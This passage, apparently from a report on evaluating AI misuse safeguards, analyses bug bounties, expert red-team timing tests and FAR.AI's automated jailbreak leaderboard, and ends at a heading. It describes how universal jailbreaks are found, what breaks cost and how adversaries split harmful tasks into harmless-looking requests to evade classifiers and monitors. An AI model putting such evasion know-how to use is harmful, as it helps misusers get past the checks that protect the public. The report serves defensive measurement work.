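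Participants also stop when further work would earn them no more money. In the first bounty, an answer with half the detail of the unsafeguarded model's answer earned as much as a complete one, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that participants might have found more powerful jailbreaks with stronger incentives. Anthropic later increased the reward by 5% for each additional answer with at least three-quarters of the detail. It also pays for every new universal jailbreak, whereas OpenAI's early bounties reserved the main prize for the first, so other participants had little reason to continue once somebody had won.

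### What the hours mean

Bounty participants work at home, when they like, so nobody can time them directly. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted each block in which a person used the system. This method misses work done away from the system and counts a whole block even if the person sent only one message. To correct the estimate, they paid participants $50 to report their own hours. The corrected estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, though they warned that self-reports may have made it too high. Anthropic's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is close to the bottom of that range.

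The only source for how long a jailbreak took to find is the person who found it, who may misremember the time or exaggerate it to make the discovery seem more impressive. Even an honest figure can mislead, because it leaves out everyone who failed. The final system's one high-risk vulnerability took its finder 30 hours, but all participants together spent 1,736 hours. Quoting only the larger number would make the safeguards look almost 60 times as strong. A developer estimating how long an adversary would need to evade the safeguards should use a figure near 30 hours if the adversary is as good as the best participant. The figure could be closer to 1,736 hours if the adversary is more like the average participant.

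### What an unclaimed prize shows

An unclaimed prize may only mean that the contest ended too early. Nobody had passed all eight questions in the first five days of Anthropic's public demonstration, but two days later there were four winners. The prize money may have helped, since the first success came three days after Anthropic announced it, but people had also had more time to learn how the classifiers behaved.

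The 1,000 hours on Fable 5 are weaker evidence than they may sound. The public demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If people found universal jailbreaks in a system at that average rate, a 1,000-hour bounty would still turn up none about three times in four. Fable 5's safeguards may be much stronger than those in the demonstration, but a bounty of that length can't establish this alone. Developers also need tests by people whose skills a bounty may not attract, such as the government teams that have attacked some of the same systems.

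Repeated bounties can become less informative if the developer trains on earlier submissions. Anthropic reserves the right to use submissions in developing its models. Cunningham and colleagues trained on some participants' exchanges and had to set aside others for a fair test. Clymer and colleagues ruled out training on red teams' attempts, because it favours the safeguards when the same people return. Recruiting new participants, or at least reporting results separately for new and returning ones, would make an unclaimed prize in a later round stronger evidence that the safeguards work.

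## Timed tests by small expert teams

Developers and governments also test safeguards with small teams of specialists. The developer often tells these testers more about the safeguards than a bounty participant could learn. The main result is how long the team takes to find a universal jailbreak, which is an estimate of the effort a highly skilled adversary would need to evade the safeguards. Teams often find one within hours, whereas participants in Anthropic's bounties spent thousands of hours in total and rarely succeeded.

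Many of the published times come from the UK AI Security Institute, which has evaluated leading models since November 2023. By the end of 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's best-known figures come from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which compares two leading systems without naming them. An expert red-teamer looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each system comply with most requests for help with biological misuse. With Model A this took ten minutes, because a jailbreak that was already public still worked. With Model B, released six months later, it took more than seven hours, and the red-teamer had to develop a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

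Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes, which the institute rounded to 40. Each time seems to come from a single search, so luck matters. If both systems were equally hard to break, and a search was as likely to succeed in one minute as in any other, the search on Model B would still take at least 42 times as long as the one on Model A in about one pair of tests out of 43. Model B's safeguards were therefore probably stronger, but two searches are too few to measure by how much. If each search's chance of success stays the same from minute to minute, a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to about 1,600. The better evidence of improvement is that a public jailbreak worked on Model A, while the red-teamer had to invent one for Model B.

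The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the same result as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The institute wrote only that the two systems came out six months apart. They may have come from different developers, so the phrase could mislead readers into thinking that one developer made its product 40 times harder to break.

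Seven hours of an expert's time is not much for a well-resourced misuser. At the $100 an hour OpenAI paid its GPT-4 experts, it would cost $700, and even the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case may have many times that much. Finding a capable expert who is willing to help would probably be harder than paying one. The institute expected a novice to need far longer than its red-teamer, though it gave no measurement. It also cautioned that a model may comply with a harmful request but give an answer that is wrong or too advanced for a novice to use.

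Safeguards had improved unevenly. Some recent systems still gave way to simple, widely available jailbreaks, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The time needed also varied by subject. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, put it at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. This 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the one between Models A and B. A developer that quotes only its time for biology may therefore give a very misleading picture of its safeguards as a whole.

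The institute offered two explanations for the difference. Developers have built some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, for only one category of misuse. Biological misuse is also easier to block because it overlaps less with legitimate requests than many other categories do.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are even harder to protect because the developer can't monitor or patch downloaded copies. Davies estimated that they are 15 times easier to break than closed systems.

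More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. The institute compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks in the Gray Swan competition, and capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. The time needed to jailbreak one model is therefore a poor guide to the time needed for the next, even if the next is much more capable.

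### Three months on OpenAI's biology safeguards

In May 2025, the UK institute began attacking the biology safeguards that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. It continued until OpenAI had released both, in July and August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes what the testers received:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released;
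- versions of the models with some of the guardrails removed;
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations;
- configurations with particular safeguards switched off, so that the team could probe the others separately.

OpenAI also turned off account bans for the testers. The two teams met about once a week. The institute reported its findings, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked them again.

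The institute's red-teaming and biosecurity experts wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained some classifiers further. Tests of the whole product were especially useful because they uncovered settings that let harmful material through without any moderation.

According to OpenAI, the institute believed the work had substantially strengthened the safeguards. Near the end, its team needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and triggered many warnings in the process. A real adversary who triggered as many would probably have lost their account. This is fairly good evidence of progress, since the team kept looking for new jailbreaks instead of only retrying old ones. But OpenAI didn't publish the number of warnings or the hours spent, so outsiders can't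 tell how much longer the last search took than the first.

The same post mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing across three campaigns but doesn't give the results. The number of hours, like an unclaimed prize, means little unless readers know who the testers were, what they were looking for and what they found.

#### The American test of ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to look for ways an outsider could attack a person using ChatGPT agent, which is a different threat from misuse by the user. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

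The result shows how much a test's findings depend on when the team stops, though it isn't evidence about safeguards against misuse. CAISI at first thought the two flaws were useless to attackers because of other protections in the product. Its experts found a way to exploit them only after further analysis. If they had run out of time a little earlier, they would have reported both flaws as harmless.

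OpenAI also wrote that CAISI had been evaluating its models' abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology for more than a year. Those evaluations are not tests of safeguards.

### Cyber safeguards in 2026

Later tests by the UK institute focused on help with cyberattacks. Its red-teamers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the test, including tasks the model carried out as an agent over several steps. OpenAI had supplied the requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

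OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the safeguards before those updates, and the institute has no comparable figure for the final version.

#### GPT-5.6

OpenAI described the safeguards of its next family of models, GPT-5.6, as its most robust yet. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the models in July, covers these safeguards at length. The cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models.

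The UK institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for the cyber safeguards in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. Its testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each exchange. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

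OpenAI worried most about this kind of jailbreak. According to its threat analysis, an attacker who wants serious help with hacking needs dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange required a new jailbreak, the attacker would need far more effort and the model would do worse work, so OpenAI concentrated on blocking universal jailbreaks. Some of the institute's jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, such as finding security flaws and writing programs to exploit them. They also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public hacking benchmarks. By contrast, the two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude Opus 4 made that model much worse at science questions.

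The tenfold increase in blocked activity is compatible with the institute's success. A safeguard can stop far more ordinary misuse than its predecessor and still fail against an expert in an afternoon, because most people whose requests trigger a cyber classifier aren't specialists who can read the monitor's reasoning.

OpenAI's own figures also suggest that its cyber safeguards were weaker than its biological ones. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The cyber examples may have been harder, but the difference fits what the institute observed the year before.

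Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June and continuing for more than a month. They had much the same inside information as the institute. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with all of their findings before launch, but it did not publish how many there were or how many hours they took to find.

#### GPT-6 Astra

Four private organisations also tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as its first model at the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's own red-teamers, who had access to the model's reasoning and to internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI put fixes in place. The private teams may have missed these weaknesses because they lacked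 that information or enough time.

Unfortunately, the card's section on jailbreak tests does not include one by the UK institute. The institute had broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round, so a failed attempt by the same team would have been much more convincing than failed attempts by other teams using different criteria.

OpenAI included an outside test of Astra's biology safeguards by SecureBio, which used its BioTIER prompts. With the safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. About one in six of the requests designated for refusal therefore got a substantive answer without a jailbreak. Some of those answers may be fairly harmless, since SecureBio had noted in its review of GPT-5.6 Sol that such responses vary in risk. Even if a universal jailbreak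 is very hard to find, a model could still answer a number of worrying questions that are asked directly.

### Why the hours are hard to compare

| Test | Domain | Testers' access | Result | What the developer fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, Model A | Biology | Not stated | Universal jailbreak in 10 minutes | Not stated |
| UK institute, Model B | Biology | Not stated | Universal jailbreak in over 7 hours | Not stated |
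| UK institute, figures in Davies's talk | Biology and other harmful content | Not stated | 5 hours for biology, 10 minutes for the rest | Not stated |
| UK institute, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | Biology | Monitor's reasoning, internal policy, prototypes, no bans | More than a dozen vulnerability reports; hours not stated | Product engineering, policy enforcement and classifiers |
| UK institute, GPT-5.5 | Cyber | Not stated | Universal jailbreak in 6 hours | Several updates, with the final version unchecked |
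| UK institute, GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording, classifier labels | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | The particular jailbreaks reported |
| Four private teams, GPT-5.6 | Cyber and biology | Much the same | Number and hours not stated, over more than a month | All findings |
| Four private teams, GPT-6 Astra | Cyber and possibly others | Feedback on which safeguards blocked a request | No jailbreak that met the criteria; hours not stated | Nothing to fix |

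The times rose from ten minutes to seven hours in 2025 and then fell to six in 2026, but the fall doesn't necessarily mean that safeguards got weaker. The seven hours are for biology and the six for cybersecurity, where it is harder to block attackers without also blocking the people who defend computer networks. The tests also differ in several other ways that could easily matter more than one hour.

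Teams use different definitions of success. The UK AI Security Institute calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first accepted any jailbreak the private teams found that produced prohibited answers to several examples, then tried it on longer hacking benchmarks to see how serious it was. For Astra, a jailbreak had to get the model to do things that OpenAI's policies prohibit and preserve its ability to do them well. A jailbreak that counted in July could have failed to count in September, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the stricter definition.

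OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions work with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, and Anthropic has published its draft of a severity scale. A shared scale would help readers compare how serious two teams' jailbreaks were, though the teams could still differ in access, skill and time.

The private teams' access may have changed between GPT-5.6 and Astra. With GPT-5.6, they could read the monitoring model's reasoning. OpenAI's description of the Astra tests mentions feedback on blocking decisions but not the monitor's reasoning. If the teams could no longer read that reasoning, their job was harder for a reason unrelated to Astra's safeguards.

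Hours can also be misleading because experienced teams work faster. OpenAI prefers red-teamers who have worked on many of its launches, because they don't have to start from scratch with each model. Suppose a team spends 200 hours learning how a company's safeguards behave, then breaks the safeguards on the company's next model in six hours and reports only those six. An equally talented newcomer might need closer to 206. Six hours is the right estimate for a criminal who has been attacking the same company's models for years.

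Better tools can also reduce the time experts need to get past safeguards. CAISI used ChatGPT agent to help look for flaws in its own safeguards. An expert with a 2026 assistant may get much more done in an hour than the same person did in 2025, so if the time needed stays the same from one year to the next, safeguards and attackers could both have improved.

Finally, the tests end for different reasons. The UK institute's tests of Models A and B ended with a success, so their times measure how long the search took. A test with a fixed deadline can end without a success. According to an interviewee in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes have as little as five days. Suppose one expert working eight hours a day needs an average of 60 hours to find a jailbreak, with the same chance of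 success in every hour. The expert would find one in about 96% of tests lasting five working weeks, but in only 49% of tests lasting five working days. About half of the shorter tests would therefore give a clean result for a safeguard that the expert can beat in a week and a half on average.

A figure in hours can measure total effort or elapsed time. Seven hours of expert effort might be a day's work for one person or less than two hours for a team of four. The phrase "within hours" in the GPT-5.6 card could mean either. To make such figures comparable, a developer would need to publish at least the hours each person worked, what they could see, what counted as success and why they stopped.

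### What privileged access does to a result

Privileged access makes a test harder on the safeguards than a real attack would be. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning knows immediately why a request failed and can correct the next attempt. Such a tester therefore probably needs fewer hours than an equally skilled outsider, but nobody has published a reliable figure for the difference. A developer could measure it by giving two similar teams the same goal and only one of them privileged access.

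The absence of bans has a similar effect. Clymer and colleagues proposed that the developer correct for it by adding a delay for each ban the red team would have received. The UK institute remarked on the many warnings in its 2025 tests, which suggests that this adjustment could have been large.

Outsiders would need more hours to find a jailbreak than a team with privileged access does. It is usually a mistake for a developer to dismiss the jailbreak for that reason, because people may not need the same access to use it. If a tester leaks it, or an outsider finds it after a much longer search, it may work for anyone with an ordinary account until the developer notices.

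Access also reveals weaknesses earlier. Suppose a monitoring model misses a certain kind of dangerous request, but the main model currently refuses all of them. A red team that attacks only the finished product will never see the monitor's mistake. If the developer later trains the main model to be less cautious, neither model will stop these requests. A team that can switch off the refusals finds the gap while it is still harmless. OpenAI's arrangement with the UK institute in 2025 allowed this kind of test. The developer should report such findings separately, however, because defeating one component doesn't show that an attacker could defeat the whole product.

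The private teams had some inside knowledge of Astra's safeguards, so their failure is more reassuring than an unclaimed public prize, provided they were as skilled as the public entrants and worked as long. But OpenAI's own staff succeeded, which shows that even a team with inside knowledge can miss weaknesses that others find.

### Retesting a patched flaw

After a team reports a jailbreak, the developer changes the safeguards and someone checks whether the jailbreak still works. This check is necessary because fixes sometimes fail, but a fix that passes may add very little to the effort needed to evade the safeguards.

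Suppose a model has one public jailbreak that an expert can find in ten minutes and 20 unknown ones, each of which would take an average of 120 hours to find. The team will nearly always find the public one first. Once the developer has patched it, the team needs an average of six hours to find one of the other 20, because any of them will do. That patch makes the search 36 times as long. Patching the second jailbreak the team finds raises the average to only 6.3 hours. To double it to 12 hours, the developer has to eliminate ten of the 20.

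A retest of the patched jailbreak would show that it no longer works after either patch. Only a new search for jailbreaks would show that the first patch made a big difference and the second made almost none. The example also shows how a single patch could produce a difference like the one between Models A and B, although the institute credited the progress it saw to added layers of safeguards and faster repairs.

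A fix can also block more than the reported jailbreak. If the developer finds out why the classifier failed and retrains it on many variations of the jailbreak, one report may eliminate ten jailbreaks. New jailbreaks became harder for the UK institute to find in 2025, which suggests that some of OpenAI's fixes were this broad. But the institute expected more testing of GPT-5.6 to turn up similar jailbreaks, so the fixes there may have been narrower, or too many weaknesses may have remained for the fixes to make much difference.

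Developers can also measure progress with jailbreaks they have already used for training. In 2025, OpenAI used a set of universal jailbreaks from the institute both to improve its monitoring and to measure it. A good score on that set shows that the monitoring handles those jailbreaks, but a new attack might still succeed.

Old attacks can also exaggerate the difference between two models. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attack software had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so those models were bound to score badly. OpenAI reduced the problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training. It also tested the main model alone, without the classifiers that customers encounter.

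When OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, cyber jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer produced working exploits on its benchmark, and neither did systematic variations on established attacks. OpenAI also searched for new kinds of jailbreak and found some that worked. It would have missed these if it had tested only known attacks and variations on them. OpenAI has said that it is testing its fixes against new and adapted attacks. The most useful result it could publish is how long a skilled team now takes to find another jailbreak that works.

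## Automated searches and the cost of a break

Expert teams differ in skill, access and what they count as success, so one team's hours are hard to compare with another's. Automated searches avoid much of this problem because software runs the same set of known attacks on every model. Researchers count how many attacks work, then divide the money spent by that number to get a price per jailbreak.

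The most detailed public example is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched in July 2026. It compared the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

### How the search works

FAR.AI started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random. One experienced red-teamer specified another 500, using techniques that tend to work in practice, without tailoring them to any particular model.

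The attacks used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber. Half were specialised technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half were plainer questions with an obviously harmful aim. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it got answers to at least three quarters of the requests (54 of 72) in one or more domains.

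Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in three stages. An attack had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, before FAR.AI tried it on all 72. This screening saves a lot of money and discards few effective attacks, since an attack that works on three quarters of requests passes the first stage about 97% of the time.

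### What FAR.AI found

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 (estimate) | Over $14,200 (estimate) |
| Requests answered without a jailbreak, out of 360, with ten tries each | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

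The red-teamer's experience made a large difference against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But the two kinds of attack mostly succeeded in the same domains, so a random search seems to be a good way to find which domains a developer has protected badly.

Neither of the weaker models yielded a universal jailbreak in biology. The full results contradict FAR.AI's claim in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested.

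Biology may be the exception because Google and SpaceXAI filter biological requests more heavily. When FAR.AI sent Gemini 3.1 Pro the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Google's systems blocked at least 97% of the biological ones before the model generated anything, but none of the cyber ones. Such filters can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's blocked hardly any of the chemical requests and GPT-5.6 Sol still withstood the attacks in that domain.

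The automated grader may also have missed some successes. FAR.AI compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The grader wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of the answers at random, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would be credited with about 48, short of the 54 it needed. The misses probably aren't random, because many attacks passed in explosives, where the grader missed 27%. Even so, the absence of biological jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it seems. The human check also included no successful attacks on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the grader's miss rate on those models is unknown.

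Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, responded that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is a fair point about the count of 231, but it doesn't explain why the same attacks failed on two competitors. Anthropic credited its sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not reply to a journalist's request for comment.

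### How to calculate the cost

FAR.AI calculated the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent on each model during the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent a total of about $3,650 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include charges for using the models but not the cost of building the toolkit, which an adversary would first have to copy or replace.

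A misuser needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to find one and stop. They assumed the attacker tries attacks in random order, screens each on eight requests, and tests those that pass on about 100. The cost is roughly the price of a request, times the average number of requests per attack, times the number of attacks tried.

Suppose a request costs 5 cents, a fifth of the attacks pass screening, and one attack in 25 is a universal jailbreak. The attacker then sends an average of 27 requests per attack, tries 25 attacks, and spends about $34. FAR.AI raises the estimate further if the successful attacks are near-duplicates of each other. This adjustment is debatable, because someone drawing attacks at random from the same pool finds a duplicate as easily as an original.

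The estimated cost of a break depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. In the cyber domain, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24 by simple division, $206 for an attacker who screens first, and $954 for one who doesn't. Cyber was Grok's weakest domain by the first method, but by the other two it was the hardest to break of the four domains where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks. The order of the models stayed the same whichever method and settings FAR.AI used, so the ranking of companies is much more trustworthy than any of the dollar amounts.

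#### Where the $14,200 comes from

The $14,200 figure for each of the two stronger models is an estimated lower limit on the cost of a break, not the amount FAR.AI spent. No attack on these models succeeded, so Timm and colleagues could not calculate an average cost per success. They instead used a statistical rule of thumb. After a number of failures in a row, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about three divided by that number. After 1,000 failures, for example, the rate is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would need at least 333 attacks on average. Multiplying such a minimum by the cost of testing an attack gives the lower limit.

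The limit applies to the average cost of a break, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. If the true average were $14,200, someone who spent a fifth of that would have about an 18% chance of success. The limit also depends on how long FAR.AI searched. Twice as many failed attacks would have roughly doubled it, even with the same safeguards. Because FAR.AI gives the same figure wherever it found no break, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, the figure can't show which of two unbroken models is stronger.

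Most importantly, the $14,200 applies only to attacks from this collection. At the $100 an hour that OpenAI paid its GPT-4 experts, the same money would buy 142 hours of a specialist's time. Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute's specialists, who had privileged access, often broke GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards within hours. An adversary who could hire someone that good would have little reason to run a random search.

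### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published version 1.0 of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. To meet it, a developer must ensure that no known or easily discovered attack built from the listed techniques can reliably get operational help from its model with the weapons and cyberattacks the test covers.

FAR.AI describes the standard as a minimum, which a model can meet and still be insecure. A model that fails it is definitely behind the state of the art, because other developers already use defences that stop these attacks. The recommended defences include filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that read the model's reasoning or its internal signals, and training the model to prioritise its developer's instructions over a user's.

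The second half of the claim is well supported. A few grading errors couldn't produce 63 universal jailbreaks, and two companies had shown that the same attacks could be stopped. FAR.AI made a stronger claim, that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". But by its own account, the strongest safeguards took more than a year of work, so a company that starts late might not catch up in a few weeks. Unlike SecureBio's question set, the test contains no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how much the defences hinder honest users. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that covers both harmful and harmless requests.

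FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. A purchaser could reasonably rule out a product that fails, but shouldn't treat a pass as proof of safety. The standard will also need new attacks to stay useful as developers train their safeguards on the listed techniques.

### What a fixed set of attacks can and can't show

This design's main advantage is that anyone with the toolkit can repeat it. FAR.AI's random search of Grok 4.5 cost about $3,650, while Anthropic paid participants $95,000 in its first bounty. A thousand attacks also give a much more precise comparison than one expert's search of each model. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of random attacks that worked were about 5% to 8% for Grok 4.5 and 1% to 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

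A developer can use the same set to check whether a new release is better than the last. Ten of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3.

The set contains no attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which FAR.AI left for later because they are expensive to run. FAR.AI acknowledged that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the test is least informative about the models that did best on it.

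It doesn't include a persistent person either. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, ran covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that GAO's testers met refusals but then obtained information that GAO judged viable for planning attacks. The two results are compatible because a few useful answers are much easier to get than a universal jailbreak. But someone who looked only at FAR.AI's zeros might not expect GAO's testers to get anything from Claude or ChatGPT.

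FAR.AI sent fixed messages, with at most a scripted follow-up. In *Proprietary problems*, the networking company Cisco found that attack success rates with single messages are a poor guide to the rates in longer conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with one message and 24.68% with several. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. Some other models resisted attacks better in the longer conversations, so a developer can't estimate the rate for longer conversations by scaling up the single-message rate.

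FAR.AI's formula for the price of a break leaves out account bans, even though the first screening stage alone involves 60,000 harmful requests to each model. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had strengthened its protections against repeated misuse. A developer could add a term for these protections by using Clymer and colleagues' method, which charges testers for each ban they would have received.

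No one checked whether the answers were correct, either. The grader tested for specific, relevant and harmful content, and the people who checked its work were red-teamers, not chemists or virologists. Timm and colleagues cited recent research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models much less accurate. Even so, $58 is only the price of getting answers and shouldn't be read as the price of a weapon.

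The ranking may not last long, because FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models come out, and all four companies have since released some. The security company F5 Labs runs its own tests, and an undated edition of its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third, behind two Claude models. F5 Labs uses different attacks, so this doesn't prove that SpaceXAI fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found, but a buyer can't assume they remain.

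Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also covers newer models and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, that chance is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Even at these low rates, a patient adversary can succeed by trying repeatedly. If attempts were independent, 40 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success with the Google model and 43% with the OpenAI model.

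### Does the weakest model set the level of safety?

FAR.AI's main reason for wanting a shared minimum standard for safeguards is that an adversary refused by one model will try another. If so, the strongest safeguards matter less than the weakest ones on any model capable enough for the job.

Suppose the criminal gang can choose between two models. The weakly guarded one is less capable, so the work takes longer.

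| Model | Evasion (hours) | Work (hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well guarded | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Weakly guarded | 1 | 90 | 91 |

The gang chooses the weakly guarded model and finishes in 91 hours. If the first developer makes its safeguards twice as hard to evade, the gang still needs 91 hours, but if the second developer makes its safeguards take 50 hours to evade, the gang needs 140. Improving the weaker safeguards therefore helps far more.

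The stronger safeguards are still useful because they delay the gang by 51 hours. Without them, the gang would use the more capable model and finish in 40 hours. The safeguards become more valuable as the gap in ability between the two models grows. A developer with the most capable model therefore can't justify weak safeguards by pointing out that a competitor's are weak too.

How well the argument applies to real models depends on the domain and on the models' abilities, which FAR.AI didn't compare. Among the four flagship models, the search found cheap alternatives for help with chemical weapons or hacking but none for biology. University of Cambridge researchers found signs that members of the terrorist group Boko Haram had used six companies' chatbots, though that doesn't show that they switched because of refusals. An adversary might also combine several models on one task, which testing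 each model separately would miss.

The model with the weakest safeguards may not be on the leaderboard, since FAR.AI ranked only closed models. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of its harmful requests and the reference answers for grading. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* ranks another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, fourth of 31 on capability but 24th on security. Even if SpaceXAI and Google matched their competitors' safeguards, an adversary could still use open-weight models like these for any task the models do well enough.

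The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses this reasoning in a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. Like Anthropic's draft scale, it compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have. Those tools include less guarded models, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. One company's weak safeguards can therefore lower the rating of a jailbreak in another company's model. If the first company improves its safeguards, the same jailbreak could become serious, so developers would need to rate old jailbreaks again when the tools available to attackers change.

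## Adversaries who split up the task

Most of the tests described so far look for jailbreaks, but an adversary may not need one. Much of the work in a large project is ordinary, so the criminal gang could ask the model only for help that looks harmless, do the rest itself, and spread its requests over several accounts or companies' models. No single answer would break the developer's rules, but together the answers could get the gang into a company's network. Researchers call this *decomposition*.

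Whether a test detects decomposition depends on what the developer counts as success. Suppose a red team gets answers to 30 harmless-looking requests and uses them to take over the practice network. A grader who looks for prohibited content in the answers finds none and reports that the safeguards held. A developer who checks whether the team reached its predetermined goal sees that it controls the network, so the safeguards failed. Under Practice 4.2 of the American guidelines, the team is judged on the goal, and detecting decomposition is one of the best reasons for doing so.

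Tests that use sets of harmful questions differ in whether testers can split up the task. In Clymer and colleagues' design, testers could get credit for an answer assembled from several conversations. OpenAI's first bounties reserved the main prize for a single prompt that worked on every question, which ruled out this approach.

The time needed to find a jailbreak may therefore overstate how much time the safeguards add. In the earlier example, the gang needed 100 hours to get past the safeguards and 40 hours to do the work. If splitting up the task avoids the first 100 hours but stretches the work to 90, the gang finishes in 90 hours instead of 140, and making jailbreaks twice as hard to find wouldn't delay it.

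A test judged by whether the red team reaches its goal also needs a comparison team with every tool except the model, because a skilled team might have taken over the network without the model.

### A benchmark for covert misuse

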